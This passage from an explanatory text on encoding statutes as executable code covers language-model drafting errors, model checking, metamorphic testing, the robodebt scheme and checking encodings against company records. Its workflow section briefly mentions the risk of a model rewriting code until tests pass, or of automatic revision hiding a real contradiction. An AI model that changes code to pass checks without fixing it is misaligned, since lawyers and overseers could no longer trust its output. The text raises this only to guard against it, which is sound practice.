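Realta's part in the third step raises a harder problem, because the regulator's guidance tells firms how the regulator is likely to enforce the Act but has no legal force. The guidance is a good basis for simulating how firms prepare for an inspection, but a weaker one for simulating court decisions. Burdon and colleagues do not think any single approach is enough, and ask encoding teams to state which one they used.

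An encoder can often keep the structure of the text and still follow the courts. For the old article 541, the encoder would write one rule for the article and a separate, labelled exception for the court decisions on minor breaches. A lawyer could then see which part came from parliament and which from the courts.

### What language models get wrong

Language models can draft an encoding much faster than a person can, but they also have to choose among interpretations. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wiles tests GPT-4 (11 January 2024 version) by asking it to translate four short English rules into a logic that represents each norm as a pair of conditions and consequences. The model had already helped write the basic code for this logic in the same session, and it could refer to a research paper on the method. Wiles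 ran the results and judged them himself.

| Error | Example | How somebody can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | A practice example called a function for checking driving licences that did not exist | The code does not run |
| Missing time | A rule sent people without a tie out of the room, but did not specify when they had to be without one | A reader looks for the time and finds none |
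| Definition mixed with duty | For "Every man is obliged to run", the code treated anyone it was given as a man | A test with someone who is not a man, or a change in the definition |
| Rule that runs but is wrong | A secretary had to record the tasks of a person who was not a manager | A test whose correct answer is known |

Leaving out the time matters especially in a simulation, where a person may be wearing a tie in one state and not in the next. Mixing the definition with the duty makes amendments harder. If the meaning of "man" changes, the encoder has to find and change every duty that uses the word, instead of correcting one rule that defines it.

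Three of the four translations ran but were wrong. In the rule about ties, which also applied to people with blond hair, the code ordered everyone to leave. The results looked good because three of the four people in the test cases did have to leave. The fourth, Alice, did not, because she wore a tie and was not blond. In the secretary's case, the model wrote the correct answer in a comment beside the test, but the code returned the opposite. The last wrong translation was of a rule that satellites must keep 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would treat a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as touching it.

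Wiles accepted all three at the time and discovered the mistakes only while preparing the paper. Even someone looking for errors can therefore miss them after reading plausible code and seeing its test results. We can't tell from four sentences and one old model how often such errors occur.

### Code that runs and code that is right

Some studies report mainly whether the generated code is well formed. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o (2024) to translate the data breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python. Nearly all the code compiled, and the model recovered most of the details the researchers were looking for, such as the structure of the provisions. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger gave GPT-4.1 (2025) a few examples and got valid syntax for French tax law in 88.8% of cases. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, cite that figure as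 evidence that translating law into code is feasible. But valid syntax means only that a computer can read the rule, and a rule that mistakenly gives a bank 60 days instead of 30 has valid syntax too.

In the proposed system, a language model writes the rules and a separate program accepts or rejects them. The program can detect when two rules conflict or when no rule covers a case. If it accepts the rules, the answers are certain to follow from them. But it could still accept the 60-day rule unless somebody had separately given it the 30-day limit.

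Models also vary in whether they can produce usable code. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models write programs for a logic solver and gave them the error messages for up to three rounds of repair. Some code still did not work after the third round, and the models differed widely in how well they fixed their mistakes.

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tests whether the code is right by comparing it with 95 decision models that experts had already written. These models run a Dutch government website where people check, for example, whether they need a permit for a wind turbine. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, wrote its own version of each from the legal text, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It always received one finished decision model as an example. In some conditions it also received labels for the actors, actions, objects and recipients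 in the text (the same roles as in a FLINT act frame), a list of the required inputs and outputs, or both.

The list of inputs and outputs helped most. It raised structural similarity to the experts' models by 37% for models that determine which rules apply, and by 54% for models that check whether an application is complete. Adding the labels to the list made almost no further difference to the structure. The list works much like the shared atoms in the Australian experiment, since both fix the vocabulary before anyone writes the rules.

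Graus then ran 58 of the models on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the generated version gave the same answer as the experts' version in 51% to 53% of cases. For models with a yes-or-no answer, agreement was about 60%, where chance would give 50%. Results varied greatly between attempts. Taking the best of five attempts for each model, a third of the generated versions gave the same answers as the experts' versions in every case.

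Two models could have similar structures and still give different answers. One generated model for wind turbine noise closely resembled the experts' version, with a structural score of 0.85 out of 1, but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. Another, for alarm systems, scored 0.37 but gave the same answer every time, because the steps it left out only passed information along. About half the steps in the experts' models were of this kind. A lawyer who compares only the structure of two encodings could therefore choose the wrong one.

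The experts' version is only one interpretation, and Graus had no second expert encoding to show how far two experts would agree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoid relying on a single correct version. They had nine models that were leading in early 2026 encode ten provisions of EU law, then used an automated comparison to find cases where the encodings gave different results. Even encodings with mostly matching structures gave different results in many cases. In one, the models split evenly on whether article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits an AI system that sorts people by race for the police, and legal commentators also disagree. Some disagreement between encoders is therefore a sign that the law is unsettled, and choosing the majority's answer would hide that.

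The best results come from US tax forms. Han and colleagues gave models from 2026 the forms, the official instructions and an empty function for each box. They compared three methods: translating everything once, letting the model revise its program after running it, and revising only the functions for boxes with wrong values. They scored the finished programs on tax returns written by accountants and not used in the revisions. The table shows the share of returns that were entirely correct.

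| Model | Translated once | Program revised after running | Only faulty boxes revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium setting) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Revision helped every model except the smallest, Qwen. Han and colleagues propose revising box by box, but this clearly beat ordinary revision only for GPT-5.5 and did worse for three models. Writing a program first also helped GPT-6. When it calculated the returns directly, with web access, it got 66% right.

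These scores show that a recent model can encode a large set of legal calculations correctly. They are weaker evidence of how well it would encode article 16 of the GDPR, because the tax authority had already interpreted the tax statute and broken it down into numbered boxes, nearly all of which have a single correct value. The forms do not cover who has the power to demand something or when a delay becomes undue. The corrections also relied on test returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program with more than 16,000 lines of code. Somebody had therefore already encoded the same law by hand, which has not been done for most statutes.

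### Drafting by model, correcting by hand

Wiles and Graus both conclude that people still have to check what the model writes. Together, the experiments suggest a way to divide the work:

1. Lawyers list the facts, acts and results that the encoding needs, and mark the terms that they consider open to dispute.
2. The lawyers write test cases with expected answers before anyone sees the code. These include people to whom the rule should not apply, like Alice with her tie.
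3. The model drafts the rules from the legal text and the agreed list.
4. A programmer runs the draft and returns error messages and failed tests to the model.
5. A lawyer and a programmer examine the remaining failures together. They decide whether the code, the test or the interpretation is at fault, and record the reason.

The second step keeps the model from writing the tests for its own code. It also reduces the problem in the Italian experiment, where one person's misunderstanding could enter both the rules and the expected answers. It helps most if one lawyer writes the tests and another reviews the draft. In the fifth step, the lawyer should not let the model just change the code until every test passes. If the disputed case is the AI system that sorts people by race, the model can write code that gives either answer, so somebody has to decide which one the simulation will use or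 run it with both.

It is less clear how much time generated drafts save. Cristani and colleagues found that people need about two hours to encode a page. Graus expects drafts to reduce the work, but measured how often they agreed with the experts, not how long a lawyer would take to correct them. If a draft is right in half the cases, finding the errors could take longer than encoding the page from scratch.

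## How are errors found inside an encoding?

A computer can do some of the search for errors by running an encoding on known cases, looking for states that should never arise, and comparing one set of rules with another. These checks don't require an answer from a court, so an encoder can repeat them after every change.

### Running a known case

In a scenario test, the encoder enters a sequence of events and then queries the resulting state. The auction example in eFLINT ends with such a query. After Bob is the last to raise his hand and the auctioneer ends the bidding, the script tests whether Bob has a duty to pay 100 plus four times the increment, and the result is "true".

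This test cannot detect a wrong increment because its query calculates the expected price from the same increment as the rules. In their explanation of the script, van Binsbergen and colleagues put the increment at 10 and Bob's debt at 140, but the code sets the increment at 20, so he owes 180. The query is true with either increment, but a query for a fixed price of 140 would have failed and exposed the mismatch.

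The jewellery case that De Vos and colleagues encoded is also a scenario test, and the program passes it even though its rules let buyers cancel without first demanding delivery. To find that fault, the encoder needs another test in which the buyer skips the demand and the expected result is that the buyer cannot cancel.

Some errors come from the interpreter even though the rules are encoded correctly. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) gives an example in which anyone who accesses a dataset must notify its controller within ten time steps. If a dataset has no other controller, the administrator takes that role. When Bob accessed X-rays controlled by Amy, the original eFLINT interpreter gave him duties to notify both Amy and the administrator, because it mishandled the condition "no other controller".

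### Searching every reachable state

Scenario tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A solver can test more thoroughly by working out every state the rules can lead to. De Vos and colleagues translate their InstAL program into answer set programming so that a designer can look through these states for any that should not exist. Their published trace contains one, in which the buyer and the seller both have the same money at once.

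The number of possible event sequences grows quickly with their length. The jewellery program has 12 kinds of outside event, which give 21 possible events when there are two parties, counting those in which a party sells something to itself. There are 194,481 possible sequences of four events and about 38 billion sequences of eight, the number of events in the jewellery case.

Nobody can read that many traces, so the designer tells the solver which ones to keep. In Clingo, one type of rule lets the solver include or omit an event, and another discards every answer that lacks a chosen feature. If the designer keeps only traces with a cancellation and no earlier demand, four events are enough to reveal the fault in the jewellery program: sale, payment, delivery deadline and cancellation. If a search finds nothing, no trace up to the chosen length has the fault.

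The search covers only states the encoding can represent. The jewellery program records delivery as a single yes-or-no fact, so no search will reach a state in which the seller has delivered 199 of 200 chairs, and an encoder who has overlooked partial delivery will not discover the omission this way.

### Checking that something never happens, or eventually does

In model checking, the encoder writes a property that every trace should have, and a program looks for a trace that lacks it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Here is one of each for the rule about notifying the controller, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

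| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬breach | No duty to notify is ever in breach |
| Liveness | □(access → ◇notify) | After every access, a notification eventually follows |

The rule does not guarantee either property. Suppose that it is time 9 and that, after Bob's access, the clock advances by one at each step. This trace is a counterexample to the safety property:

| Step | What happens | Must Bob notify Amy? | Is he in breach? |
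|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Amy controls the X-rays | No | No |
| 1 | Bob accesses them at time 9 | Yes, by time 19 | No |
| 2 to 10 | Times 10 to 18 pass | Yes | No |
| 11 | Time 19 passes | Yes | Yes |

Bounded model checking examines traces only up to a fixed length. With a limit of 10 steps, the checker would report no breach of this rule, but with a limit of 11 it would find Bob's. An encoder therefore has to consider the longest deadline when setting the limit.

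A counterexample to the liveness property must be infinite, because Bob could still notify Amy after any finite number of steps. A checker can display an infinite trace if it returns to an earlier state and can repeat the same steps forever. For a state to repeat here, the clock must stop at a final value.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues report a translation of eFLINT for the model checker nuXmv, and used it to demonstrate checks of safety and liveness properties. De Geus described the translation in a 2022 master's thesis. The scenarios can be partly abstract, so an encoder could specify that Bob accesses the X-rays and leave open what everyone else does. Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues applied nuXmv to legal contracts and evaluated their approach on two contracts inspired by real ones.

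The eFLINT translation has two requirements:

- **Finite domains.** If a bid can be any whole number, one state has infinitely many possible successors, and the checker can't try them all. The encoder has to restrict the values, for example to prices of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.
- **A closed world.** Nobody can supply the unknown facts for every trace a checker examines, so missing facts count as false. If "minor breach" is one of them, the checker will never test a minor breach unless the encoder adds a starting state or an event that makes it true.

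An encoder can put these restrictions in a separate extension instead of keeping one version of the rules for checking and another for use. But restricting a type can change what a rule means. An eFLINT rule that goes through "every" value of a type covers only the values currently true if the type is infinite, but all possible values if the type is finite. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe a rule that counts numbers when only 1, 3 and 5 are true. It returns 3 if the type includes all integers and 5 if it is limited to the integers from 1 to 5.

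The notification rule has the same problem. If the encoder only required the time to be a value from 1 to 30, Bob could record an access at time 9 as an access at time 20 and gain 11 more steps to notify Amy. The checker would be testing a more lenient rule than the one in use. To prevent this, the encoder can add a condition that the recorded time must be true in the current state.

### Permitted acts that end in a breach

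Bob performed only one act, the access, and he had permission for it, but he still broke his duty. With a few extra lines of Clingo code, the newer eFLINT interpreter can find every trace, within the limits of the search, in which all acts are permitted but some duty is broken. Esterhuyse and colleagues describe these traces as counterexamples to the claim that people who take only permitted actions violate no duties.

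Almost any law with a deadline will produce such traces, because doing nothing is not an act and needs no permission. Most of them reveal no error. Bob, for example, could have notified Amy but didn't. The encoder should look for traces where the person had no permitted way to fulfil the duty, as with the robot whose only available moves led to occupied offices.

The published encoding of GDPR article 16 contains such a case, because it has no rule for replacing Ana's old address. A search limited to permitted acts would therefore find no way for her bank to end its duty to correct the address, unless Ana moved back to her old home. The GDPR doesn't put banks in this position, so the error is in the encoding.

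### Finding cases where two encodings disagree

If two people have encoded the same provision, a solver can look for facts on which their versions give different answers. Vernie and Grabmair used this method to compare the language models' encodings of EU law. Each encoding is a tree of conditions with a yes-or-no result. The method has four steps:

1. A language model matches the conditions that mean the same thing in different encodings.
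2. For each pair, a program finds the most detailed conditions that both versions share and treats these as the inputs.
3. A solver finds every combination of inputs for which one version returns "yes" and the other "no". It reduces each combination to the facts that force the disagreement.
4. A language model turns selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to read.

One disagreement was over the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers against certain terms they did not individually negotiate. The encodings differed on how to combine two conditions: the business drafted the term in advance, and it cannot prove that the consumer negotiated the term.

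| Drafted in advance? | No proof of negotiation? | Kimi K2.5 (both required) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not negotiated | Not negotiated |
| Yes | No | Negotiated | Not negotiated |
| No | Yes | Negotiated | Not negotiated |
| No | No | Negotiated | Negotiated |

The solver's case matched the third row. In the story, a gym manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to 500 euros, and the gym can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Under Kimi's version, the clause is fair, while under the other two it is unfair. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because the rule about proof is a procedural safeguard, not an extra requirement.

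The study's 90 encodings formed 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison. Nearly half of these gave the same answer in every case. Even among the quarter of pairs with the most in common, only 42% did. Pairs with very little in common nearly always agreed, but only because the solver had almost nothing to compare. The researchers selected 148 disagreements to turn into stories.

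The comparison can't find an error that both encodings share. For example, Kimi and GLM-5.1 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that was not negotiated, but in the directive it is only one situation in which a term counts as not negotiated. The method also depends on the language model's matching of conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair tested for consistency but not for correctness.

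Another use they suggest is comparing the encodings of a statute before and after an amendment. For article 541 of the Japanese Civil Code, every difference should involve a minor breach or another point that the reform changed. Any other difference would be a sign that the programmer had altered something by accident.

### Comparing related cases

When nobody knows the right answer for one case, it may still be clear how two answers should relate. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used this idea to test OpenTaxSolver, the free program whose returns Han and colleagues later used to correct generated tax code. In a metamorphic test, a program changes one detail of an invented taxpayer and checks whether the result changes in a suitable way. For example, if x is at least 65, y is under 65, and they are otherwise identical,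 then

F(x) ≥ F(y)

where F is the tax refund, with a negative value for tax owed. The test doesn't require anyone to know what either refund should be.

With the help of tax experts, the researchers wrote 16 such relations for 2020 and adapted them to 2018, 2019 and 2021. One concerned the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not receive it, so claiming the credit should not have changed their refund. Their tool generated more than 18,000 test cases for this relation in 15 minutes, and the 2020 version of the software failed all of them because it did not check the couple's income.

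It also failed most of the more than 19,000 cases for married people filing separately, who were not eligible in 2020 either. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed both sets of tests, so repeating old tests after every update is worthwhile. The study also found errors when the refund was close to zero, and in rare cases after an update let users choose an option explicitly.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence of correctness than failing them is of an error. After 90 variations on a case pass in a row, the tool treats at least 95% of the variations as correct. An error that affects 1% of variations would go undetected in 90 random tests about 40% of the time (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40). And if the software gave every taxpayer $100 too much, both sides of the comparison would rise by the same amount and the test would still pass.

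The relations are also interpretations of the law, and they can go out of date. Married people filing separately became eligible for the credit in 2021, so a test based on the 2020 relation would have flagged an error in software that correctly gave them the credit.

Metamorphic tests work for acts and duties as well as taxes. Extending a deadline should never put someone in breach earlier, and adding an unrelated customer should not change what a bank owes Ana. Renaming a type should have no effect, but in the original eFLINT interpreter, renaming "user" to "agent" reversed the answer to whether the administrator controlled Amy's X-rays.

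### Is the contradiction in the law or in the code?

A solver can also check whether a set of rules contradicts itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that encodes financial regulations as constraints and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the system revises the encoding until they can.

This check can miss a contradiction. Suppose one rule requires a seller to deliver within seven days of a sale and another forbids delivery in that period. Both are satisfied if there is no sale, so the solver reports that the rules are consistent. The encoder has to add a sale as a fact and run the check again. Automatic revision can also hide a contradiction. If the statute contradicts itself, the system may keep changing the code until the contradiction disappears.

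A study of section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code shows how hard it can be to locate the fault. People who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, or $500,000 for a couple filing jointly. They must normally have owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years. Someone who has to sell early, for example because of a new job, gets part of the exclusion, calculated from the limit for one person or the limit for a couple, "whichever is applicable". The section doesn't specify which limit applies when only one spouse meets the two-year test.

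The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified this problem. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency in the Internal Revenue*, tested whether an encoding in Prolog could detect it. In their main example, the husband meets the test in full, but the wife has lived in the house for only 12 of the 24 months. The two readings give different exclusions:

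- **Separate limits, added together:** $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000
- **One joint limit, reduced:** 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

The program ran both readings on the same facts and reported a contradiction whenever the amounts differed. The researchers then varied the time since one spouse had last used the exclusion, with every other condition fully met. The readings disagreed from 1 to 23 months and agreed from 24 months on. At one month, one reading gave $260,417 and the other gave $20,833.

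The first version of the code could not have shown any of this, because GPT-4o had drafted it with only one of the two readings. With GPT-5's help, the researchers compared their code with Lawsky's and found three more errors. The code ignored two of the three time periods that the section requires, reduced the exclusion even for people who met the test in full, and let one spouse's history count for both. The researchers already knew about the contradiction when they wrote both readings into the code, and they used the program to work out when the readings diverge.

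Part of the divergence also comes from a choice the encoder has to make. To reduce a joint limit, the program needs a single number of months for the couple, and the section gives no rule for combining 24 and 12.

| Months used for the couple | Joint limit, reduced | Separate limits, added together |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter period (12) | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| The average (18) | $375,000 | $375,000 |
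| The longer period (24) | $500,000 | $375,000 |

With the average, the two readings always give the same result, because half of $500,000 is $250,000. An encoder who had chosen the average would have concluded that the section was consistent.

The statute's wording is still ambiguous, because it supports more than one calculation. But Yadamsuren and colleagues mention in a footnote that a federal regulation has settled the matter, and under it the spouses' separate limits are added together. A simulation of today's taxpayers should use that rule, and a contradiction found in the statute's text would not affect them. The first version of the code, though faulty, was correct on this point.

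### An encoding that passes every check

Suppose an encoder mistakes the GDPR's one-month outer limit for the definition of "undue delay". Checks inside the encoding can all miss this error. The encoder writes a test in which the bank corrects Ana's address after 29 days, expects no breach, and gets none. A search finds no impossible states and confirms that every duty can end. A colleague who made the same assumption writes a second encoding, and the two agree in every case. The encoding also passes a check that a longer delay never turns a breach into compliance.

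The mistake goes unnoticed because every check relied on the encoder's own reading or a colleague's identical one. Bae warns that grading a legal program this way can overstate how well it works, since agreement with the program's author counts as success. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the encoding with a source that does not depend on that reading.

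## How is an encoding checked against the law it represents?

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a program, which became known as robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. The program worked as designed, but it applied a rule that the law does not contain.

### The robodebt averaging rule

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, sets out how the program worked:

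1. It took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax office data.
2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that the report was correct.
5. If the person didn't, the agency demanded repayment of part of the benefit.

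Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reports to the agency | No claim, so no report | A$0 |
| Income the program assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

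A person who had reported her income accurately would still owe money unless she could prove what she had earned in each fortnight, and the program went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. A lawful demand requires, as a precondition, that the person was overpaid. The program instead required that the average exceeded the reported income and that the person had not proved otherwise, so missing evidence counted against her.

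A royal commission later found that this method broke the income rules in Australia's Social Security Act. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports on a woman's 2019 case, in which the judge stated in the orders that the decision-maker had no evidence for assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The government also conceded that it had unlawfully added a 10% penalty and taken her tax refund.

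According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some of those affected went without food and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

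Internal checks would have missed the fault because the computer correctly carried out a faulty rule. A simulation based on the same rule would have wrongly shown widespread cheating among people who had told the truth. An expert's reading of the law, an official calculator, or records of real cases can reveal such a fault from outside the system.

### Reading the law as a court would

The team behind the Australian copyright experiment calls the first kind of comparison legal alignment, which means bringing an encoding as close as possible to the meaning a court would give the provision. Their process follows the way Australian courts interpret statutes:

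1. Read the provision and list its elements.
2. Read it in the context of the whole Act, including the definitions, and of relevant material outside it, such as case law.
3. Consider what parliament wanted the Act to achieve.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the courts' general principles, such as the presumption that a new law does not apply to past events.
5. Return to the text, settle the meaning and write the rules.
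6. Test the rules on cases whose results are known from the Act or from court decisions.

The second step would catch the mistake of treating the GDPR's one-month limit as the definition of "undue delay", since article 12(3) would not need both phrases if they meant the same thing. A literal encoding of the old article 541 of the Japanese Civil Code would fail at the sixth step, in a test based on the court decisions about minor breaches.

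The law's context and purpose also counted against robodebt. In ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social security expert Peter Whiteford argues that averaging income went against long-standing law and policy. It assumed that many people on benefits had stable earnings all year, which experts had long known to be untrue.

Legal alignment cannot prove that an encoding is legally correct, because Australian federal courts rule only on actual disputes and an encoding team can't ask one to approve its rules in advance.

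### Source links and expert review

Reviewers can work more systematically if each rule is linked to the legal text behind it. The fragments of legal text in FLINT frames, which van Binsbergen and colleagues describe, can serve as such links. Reviewers can then look for sentences of the law that have no matching rule. These may be omissions, like the second sentence of GDPR article 16, which is missing from the published eFLINT encoding. Reviewers can also look for rules the encoder added without a source in the text, such as that encoding's requirement that the customer first demand a correction. Such additions may be justified, but they need an explanation.

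Linking robodebt's averaging rule to the law would have required a provision that let the agency treat yearly income as if the person had earned it evenly across the year. The government eventually admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way.

A link shows which text the encoder used, but not whether the encoder interpreted it correctly or missed other relevant texts. Transitional provisions, for example, are easy to miss. In Korea they appear at the end of the amending decree, so an encoder could link every rule to the main text and still leave them out.

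Many lawyers also cannot read the code they are supposed to review. For the DAPRECO project, which wrote provisions of the GDPR as logical formulas, Cesare Bartolini, Gabriele Lenzini and Cristiana Santos developed a review method in which legal experts see a readable version of each formula. They tried it on article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing, and article 7(1), which requires a controller relying on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A lawyer reading a plain version of the formula for article 7(1) can notice, for example, if the formula requires consent but not proof of consent.

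The trial showed that lawyers could give useful comments on formulas written in a logic they did not know. It covered only two short provisions, too few to show how many errors such a review would find in the whole regulation. The lawyers' approval applies to the readable version, so it covers the formulas only if the translation between the two is accurate.

Expert review also depends on what information the reviewers receive. Legal advice from 2014 warned that robodebt's averaging might not be consistent with the law, but in April 2017 Australia's Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission's report also includes the royal commission's finding that further legal advice, given in 2017, was wrong and influenced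 by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. For a simulation, the equivalent is to publish the encoding with links to its sources, so that people with no stake in the result can examine it.

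### Official calculators and test sets

Some governments already have a calculator or test cases for the law being encoded, so an encoder can run the same cases through the new encoding and compare the results. Bae summarises three French projects by Denis Merigoux and colleagues that show what this comparison can and can't reveal.

| Project | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mlang, for income tax | The tax administration's private tests, written by lawyers | Passed all 476 usable tests for 2018, and later tests for 2018 to 2021 |
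| Catala, for family benefits | The official benefits simulator and OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits | Matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca |
| Catala, for housing benefits | Legal analysis and interviews | Revealed small choices of interpretation in the encoding |

Mlang is a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for the language in which the French tax administration writes its income tax rules. Mlang passed 476 tests, which is strong evidence that it runs those rules as the administration intends. But the rules and the tests both come from the administration, so the tests would not reveal a mistake about the tax statute that is present in both.

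In Catala, a programming language designed for law, the encoder writes the code beside the legal text. The family benefits project could therefore compare an encoding written from the text with two existing programs, OpenFisca and the official simulator. With only Catala and OpenFisca, a difference would have shown that one was wrong but not which. Because Catala agreed with the official simulator, OpenFisca was the likelier source of the error, and the project could then confirm this against the legal text.

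Legal analysis and interviews revealed the choices in the housing benefits code, without any comparison of results. Suppose the law doesn't specify whether to round a benefit before or after deducting the tenant's own contribution. If the encoder and the official programmer both round afterwards, their programs will give the same result in every case, and no test will show that either made a choice.

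A trusted calculator can also depart from the law. Bae compared tax programs written by language models with TAXSIM, a US tax calculator that economists use for research. For 2013 to 2017, the law reduced a high earner's personal exemptions by two percentage points for each $2,500 of income above a limit, "or fraction thereof". Someone $3,000 above the limit had started a second step and so lost 4% of their exemptions. TAXSIM reduces exemptions in proportion to the excess income, which gives 2.4%. On 52 test returns, the generated programs followed the statute but were counted as wrong because their results differed from TAXSIM's by $2 to $52.

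A bigger problem was that TAXSIM mixed some 2022 figures into its 2023 calculations, which made one invented taxpayer's bill $176,593 instead of $173,949.50. Bae dropped 2023 from the comparison. Disagreements between TAXSIM and several generated programs revealed the error, so it is worth investigating disagreements before deciding which side to correct.

### Grading a rule against what companies reported

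Real cases can provide answers that don't come from a test set. The main part of Bae's study, which ran language models in November 2026, used the annual reports of Korean listed companies, where each company states whether it is a small or medium enterprise (SME). SME status brings advantages in tax, finance and public procurement.

Deciding whether a company is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) requires at least five provisions. The company's average revenue over three years must be below the limit for its industry, its assets must be below 500 billion won, and it must be sufficiently independent of larger businesses. A company that outgrows the limits normally keeps its status for a three-year grace period, which it can use only once. The size limits changed completely in 2015, and a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old limits remain SMEs until 31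 March 2018.

Bae, who is not a lawyer, wrote these provisions as a program, leaving out the independence requirement. The program decided 10,901 cases, each covering one company in one financial year. The cases came from 1,677 companies and the years 2015 to 2023. The table shows how often the program's answers matched the companies' own statements.

| Rules in the program | All years | 2015–2017 | Average revenue within 20% of the limit |
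|---|---|---|---|
| Size limits and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% | 73.5% |
| With the transitional provision | 88.9% | 89–90% | 75.7% |
| With the transitional provision, and the grace period available only once | 89.1% | 89–90% | 76.8% |

The transitional provision adds only about one percentage point over all nine years because it stopped protecting companies in March 2018. It made a clear difference while it was in force, and a simulation of the 2015 reform without it would have shown many companies losing SME status too early.

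The companies' later reports support this explanation. Bae found 98 companies that were too large under the new limits in 2015 to 2017 but reported SME status throughout. Of the 94 that also disclosed their status for 2018, 29% had lost SME status, compared with 5.5% of all SMEs.

The 89% agreement should be compared with the 66% that a program would reach by always answering "SME", since 66% of the cases were SMEs. In the cases on the German rule on minimum numbers of hospital operations, the hospital was entitled to operate 92% of the time, so a program that always answered "entitled" would score 92% but miss every refusal. The best version of the program that checked the number of operations scored 90% and identified 85% of the refusals.

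Small improvements in agreement can also be misleading. When Bae applied the 2025 size limits to earlier years, agreement for the size test alone rose from 85.3% to 85.8%. This gain came from applying the wrong law, since those limits were not yet in force.

The program's results still differed from the records in 1,183 cases. In a sample of 60 of these, the most common pattern was a company below the limits that did not report SME status, which made up about a third of cases after weighting. These companies may have failed the missing independence requirement. Another 27% could have used up their grace period before the data began. When Bae removed companies in large business groups designated by the competition authority, agreement rose to 90.0%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from missing facts, though the records also contain mistakes by companies that misread the law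 or copied an old statement.

### When records test a disputed reading

The transitional provision contains a sentence that lawyers could read in two ways. It states that companies protected under it do not count as SMEs through the grace period. This could apply only while the protection lasts, or it could rule out a grace period altogether. For a company that stays above the new limits, the readings give these results:

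| Report for | Grace period allowed after the protection | No grace period at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | SME | SME |
| 2018–2020 | SME | Not an SME |
| 2021 onwards | Not an SME | Not an SME |

No court or ministry had decided the question. Bae's program allowed no grace period, and its answers differed from those of the other reading in 189 cases involving 78 companies. The records supported the program in 130 of these cases and the other reading in 59. Counting by company is safer, since one company can appear up to three times. The records supported the program for 51 companies and the other reading for 26, with one tie.

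The wording of the reports supports the same reading. Six companies said when they had lost their status, and all gave 31 March or 1 April 2018, when the protection ended. Nine companies' reports consistently fitted the other reading, but eight of those companies had repeated the sentence from their 2017 report word for word until 2020.

The result was sensitive to errors in the data. A script had extracted the companies' answers from their reports, and an audit found about 2% of them wrong. Before the corrections, the count was 113 to 104, from which an encoder could have learned almost nothing. Bae then checked all 189 disclosures by hand, and a second person, who could not see the first set of answers, reached almost the same split. Every case should be read by a person when only a few cases decide the question.

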